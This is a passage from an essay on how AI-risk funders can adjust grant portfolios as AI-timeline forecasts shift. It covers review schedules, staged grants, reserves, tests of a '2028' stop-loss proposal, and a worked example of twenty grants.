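The reviews did find the problem with the upstream defences, and the agency moved that deadline by 15 years without writing a new plan. But a scheduled review does not help much if people don't update the decision date when the evidence changes. A community that uses this method should recalculate its decision dates whenever it changes an arrival date or a lead time.

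### A procedure for AI risk

A funder could review forecasts every quarter, about as often as the AI Futures Project publishes. The reviewers would record the probability of reaching one milestone by each of several fixed dates, next to the previous quarter's figures. They would also note how much of each change came from events, from a new model or definition, and from the passing of time.

Reviewers shouldn't discuss projects at the meeting where they update the forecast. Someone whose programme makes sense only if AI arrives late has a motive to argue for late arrival, and someone raising money for an emergency has a motive to argue for early arrival. Before seeing the new forecast, the staff responsible for projects would separately write down how far it would have to move before they changed each one. A second meeting would compare the forecast with these thresholds. In a small field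 the same people may attend both meetings, which would make the separation imperfect, and nobody seems to have tested whether it improves decisions about AI risk.

Staged grants let a funder act on the result without breaking promises. The funder approves a seven-year programme but pays for one year at a time, on conditions that both sides agree at the start. But a good researcher may not leave a secure job for one guaranteed year. The funder can offer a long notice period, perhaps nine months with pay, though it then takes longer to move the money.

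The funder also needs an uncommitted reserve, so that it can add urgent projects without ending existing ones and avoid most of the disruption of switching. A sensible size is the amount it would want to move after the largest change in forecasts it thinks plausible before more money arrives. Since money in reserve does no good if AI arrives first, the funder should set a date by which it will spend whatever is left. It can't keep researchers idle, but it can keep a list of people whose present work is close to what a likely emergency would require and who have agreed to move at short notice.

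Finally, each plan should include a written fallback for early arrival and another for late arrival. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 may allow, or if it assumes that the crucial events come in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. Doctoral students and people founding a field can't avoid the first fault, so the test suits a whole portfolio better, where a few slow projects do no harm if others cover the early case.

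An individual project can prepare for both short and long timelines. Researchers on a six-year programme could summarise their best ideas every few months, so that other people or AI systems could continue the work if they ran out of time. A campaign for an immediate pause could decide now what its staff will do in 2029 if there has been neither a pause nor a superintelligence.

The fallback for early arrival is harder to write than the one for late arrival. Mowshowitz says he has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company built it in 2027, so for him the early plan has to include getting more time. But if governments or companies slow AI down, it will arrive later, and the same people will need their fallback for late arrival.

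### Would a quiet 2028 be a fair test?

Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed that the rationalist community stop and seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 felt "basically like it does today" (June 2025). Valentine suspected that some of the alarm came more from emotional distress than from AI, and compared it to a Shepard tone, a looped sound that seems to rise forever. Valentine also argued that frightening people into action might suit a house fire, but leaves them exhausted after two decades.

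Valentine called the proposal a collective "stop loss order", after an investor's instruction to a broker to sell a share if its price falls to a stated level. Valentine named a date but left readers to define "basically like it does today", so the trigger is less clear than a share price. Nobody has the authority to carry out such an order for a whole community, as a broker does for an investor.

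Readers mostly objected to the date. One said the people they knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. The same reader estimated that 2028 was too early to test about 80% of registered predictions. Even Kokotajlo, who said he had believed the short timeline when he wrote *AI 2027*, replied that he now gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028. Another commenter thought it was backwards to work frantically now and relax in 2028, because the danger would probably be closer by then.

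Suppose one forecaster gave AI a 10% chance of arriving before 2028 and a sceptic gave it 1%. If AI doesn't arrive by then, the forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 90% and the sceptic 99%, so the odds shift towards the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1. A reader who began undecided between them should move from 50% to 52% in the sceptic's favour, which is too small a change to justify redirecting a community.

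January 2028 has become a better test since then. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave AI a 35% to 65% chance of matching top experts before 2028. If it doesn't, the odds favouring the view of a sceptic who gave 5% over theirs will rise by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7. A reader who started at 50% should then give the sceptic's view a 59% to 73% chance of being the better one. That would justify reviewing how much effort goes into preparing for very early arrival, but not abandoning that effort. The result would count very little against forecasters who still expect AI to reach that level in the 2030s.

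A quiet year is also poor evidence about danger. One reply to *Consider chilling out in 2028* pointed out that such a year would suggest superintelligence is further away, but people would know no more about how it will behave. The commenter would be more reassured if AI progress came to need even more computing power, or if algorithms improved more slowly despite companies' wide use of capable coding AI. METR's report on Anthropic is evidence against such a slowdown in algorithms.

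Valentine accepted that the proposal had not engaged with people's actual forecasts, but still wanted to know what anyone could observe by 2028 that would distinguish a worsening situation from a community in distress. The replies mostly offered evidence about timelines instead. One reader expected growth in computing power to slow by about 2030 unless AI had transformed the world first, and suggested 2032 or 2034 as a fairer date. Another thought there might be signs of a slowdown in 2027 or 2028, if nobody was starting to build five-gigawatt training systems. The same reader said fast-growing revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 would be an early sign that no slowdown was coming. Their combined revenue has since passed $100 billion a year.

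Observations like these make better triggers than a date alone, because they can strongly favour one forecast before either forecaster's median date has passed. Suppose an event is 80% likely if AI is close and 20% likely if it isn't. Someone who was at 50% on AI being close should move to 80% if the event happens and to 20% if it doesn't. People should write down both probabilities before the event. If they can't agree that the two differ by much, the event isn't worth using as a trigger.

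A fairer version of Valentine's trigger might set a test for 31 January 2028. If METR judges on that date that no company has a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that the leading company is improving its models less than 1.3 times as fast as before October 2025, each participating funder would decide within a month whether to move money from preparing for early arrival to preparing for late arrival. The agreement would lapse if governments or companies had deliberately slowed AI in the meantime. Without this condition, people could say after any failed forecast that their warnings had prevented the event, as Valentine expected some to say about *AI 2027*.

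The funders would need a matching trigger for early arrival. They could agree to spend their reserves if METR or a similar organisation found that the pace had doubled at a second company. A finding from a second company would be more informative than another report on Anthropic, because it would show whether the acceleration is general.

### Twenty grants and two new forecasts

A hypothetical funder supports 20 projects in January 2027, at $1 million a year each, and keeps another $3 million in reserve. Eight projects will take effect after one year, six after three years and six after seven. The median forecast for transformative AI is initially January 2035. In July 2027 it changes to January 2032, and in January 2028 it changes to January 2034.

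The funder has rated how much good each slower project would do if it finished in time, as a multiple of the good that the best unfunded one-year project would do with the same money. All six three-year projects are rated 1.5 or higher. The seven-year projects are rated 1.8, 2, 2.2, 2.5, 3 and 4.

If AI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived already, a project that will take effect in L years needs a rating of at least 2 to the power (L − 1)/m, where m is the number of years until the median date. In January 2027, a seven-year project needs 2 to the power 6/8, or 1.68, so the funder was right to support all six. The table gives the rating needed at each review.

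| | January 2027 | July 2027 | January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival date | January 2035 | January 2032 | January 2034 |
| Three-year project already under way | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Seven-year project already under way | 1.68 | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| New seven-year project | 1.68 | 2.52 | 2.00 |

In July 2027, the three seven-year projects with the lowest ratings fall below the cutoff, and the other 17 are unaffected. The funder has paid for the first year of all its grants, so it doesn't cancel anything. It warns the three teams that it may not renew their grants and asks them to write up the parts of their work that others could use. It spends its reserve on three new one-year projects and raises the standard for new seven-year proposals to 2.52.

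**In January 2028** the line falls to 1.78. All three projects are above it again, including the one rated 1.8, so the funder renews them for a second year. The eight original one-year projects have finished, so the funder has $8 million to allocate. It puts $3 million back into the reserve and offers the rest to new applicants, including seven-year projects with ratings above 2.

A funder that had cancelled the three projects in July would now want to revive some of them. But they would have to start again and would take seven years to have an effect, so each would need a rating of 2 to be worth funding. The project rated 1.8 would now fall short, and the one rated 2 would be exactly at the threshold.

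Waiting can also cost money. If the median had stayed at January 2032, the line in January 2028 would have been 2.38, and the funder would have ended all three grants then, after spending $1.5 million on them since July that it could have used better. That is a fairly small cost, because the median was still more than four years away and the reserve had already paid for the most urgent work.

Real ratings are much less exact than these. A funder can't reliably tell a project rated 1.8 from one rated 2.2, so it should treat any project near the cutoff as a tie and decide based on what would be lost by stopping it. Even a three-year change in the forecast put only three of the 20 grants in doubt, which is the more useful result.

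### When triggers are unclear, measures wear out or reviews come too late

People may disagree about whether a trigger has occurred, as Anthropic and Cotra did over the company's own threshold for dramatic acceleration. A community can decide in advance who will judge this and what to do if the judge is unsure. For example, the funder might start hiring immediately but wait for a clear answer before closing any programme.

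The evidence will also often be noisy. METR's task-length estimate for Opus 4.6 was too uncertain to show whether the model had passed a trigger set at 24 hours. Using two measures helps, but the funder has to decide whether to act when either one signals an acceleration or only when both do. Suppose each measure detects a real acceleration 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 20% of the time, and that their errors are independent.

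| Rule | Detects a real acceleration | Gives a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one measure alone | 80% | 20% |
| Act if either measure passes its trigger | 96% | 36% |
| Act only if both do | 64% | 4% |

The funder should treat either measure alone as enough for small steps that it can reverse, such as calling a meeting or spending part of the reserve. It should require both before ending a research programme. If both measures use the same company's data, their errors won't be independent, and the second will add much less evidence than the table suggests.

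Measures also stop being informative. Once models solve nearly every problem in a benchmark, as they now do on FrontierMath, further progress hardly shows. Other measures depend partly on people's decisions. The number of Thames Barrier closures depends on the sea, but also on how often the agency decides to use the barrier. An AI company can tune its models to a benchmark, or redact the figures that outsiders rely on. A funder should choose a replacement for each measure before it stops being informative, and should hold a review if an important source of evidence disappears. If METR lost its access to Anthropic, for example, the absence of alarming reports would no longer be reassuring.

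The most serious objection is that AI may move faster than any schedule of reviews. If news arrives at a random time, the average delay before the next review is half the interval between reviews. The table gives the chance that AI arrives during that delay, assuming a constant chance of arrival over time.

| Reviews | Median 5 years away | Median 2 years away | Median 1 year away |
|---|---|---|---|
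| Yearly | 7% | 16% | 29% |
| Quarterly | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Monthly | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Yearly reviews are tolerable for someone who expects AI in the 2030s but much too slow for someone who expects it in 2027. Quarterly reviews are adequate for most funders, as long as a trigger can also start one early. A funder that waited until a January review to discuss the METR report would have lost two months when Christiano thought there might be only six to twelve.

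Frequent reviews give people more chances to react to noise. A funder can reduce this risk by checking its triggers every month but reopening its grants only when one has occurred. It can also act faster by planning its response in advance. If the board has already agreed which three projects it would fund after a report like METR's, and has checked the applicants and drafted the contracts, its staff can send the money within days. Without that preparation, the paperwork may take three months even if the funder notices the news at once.
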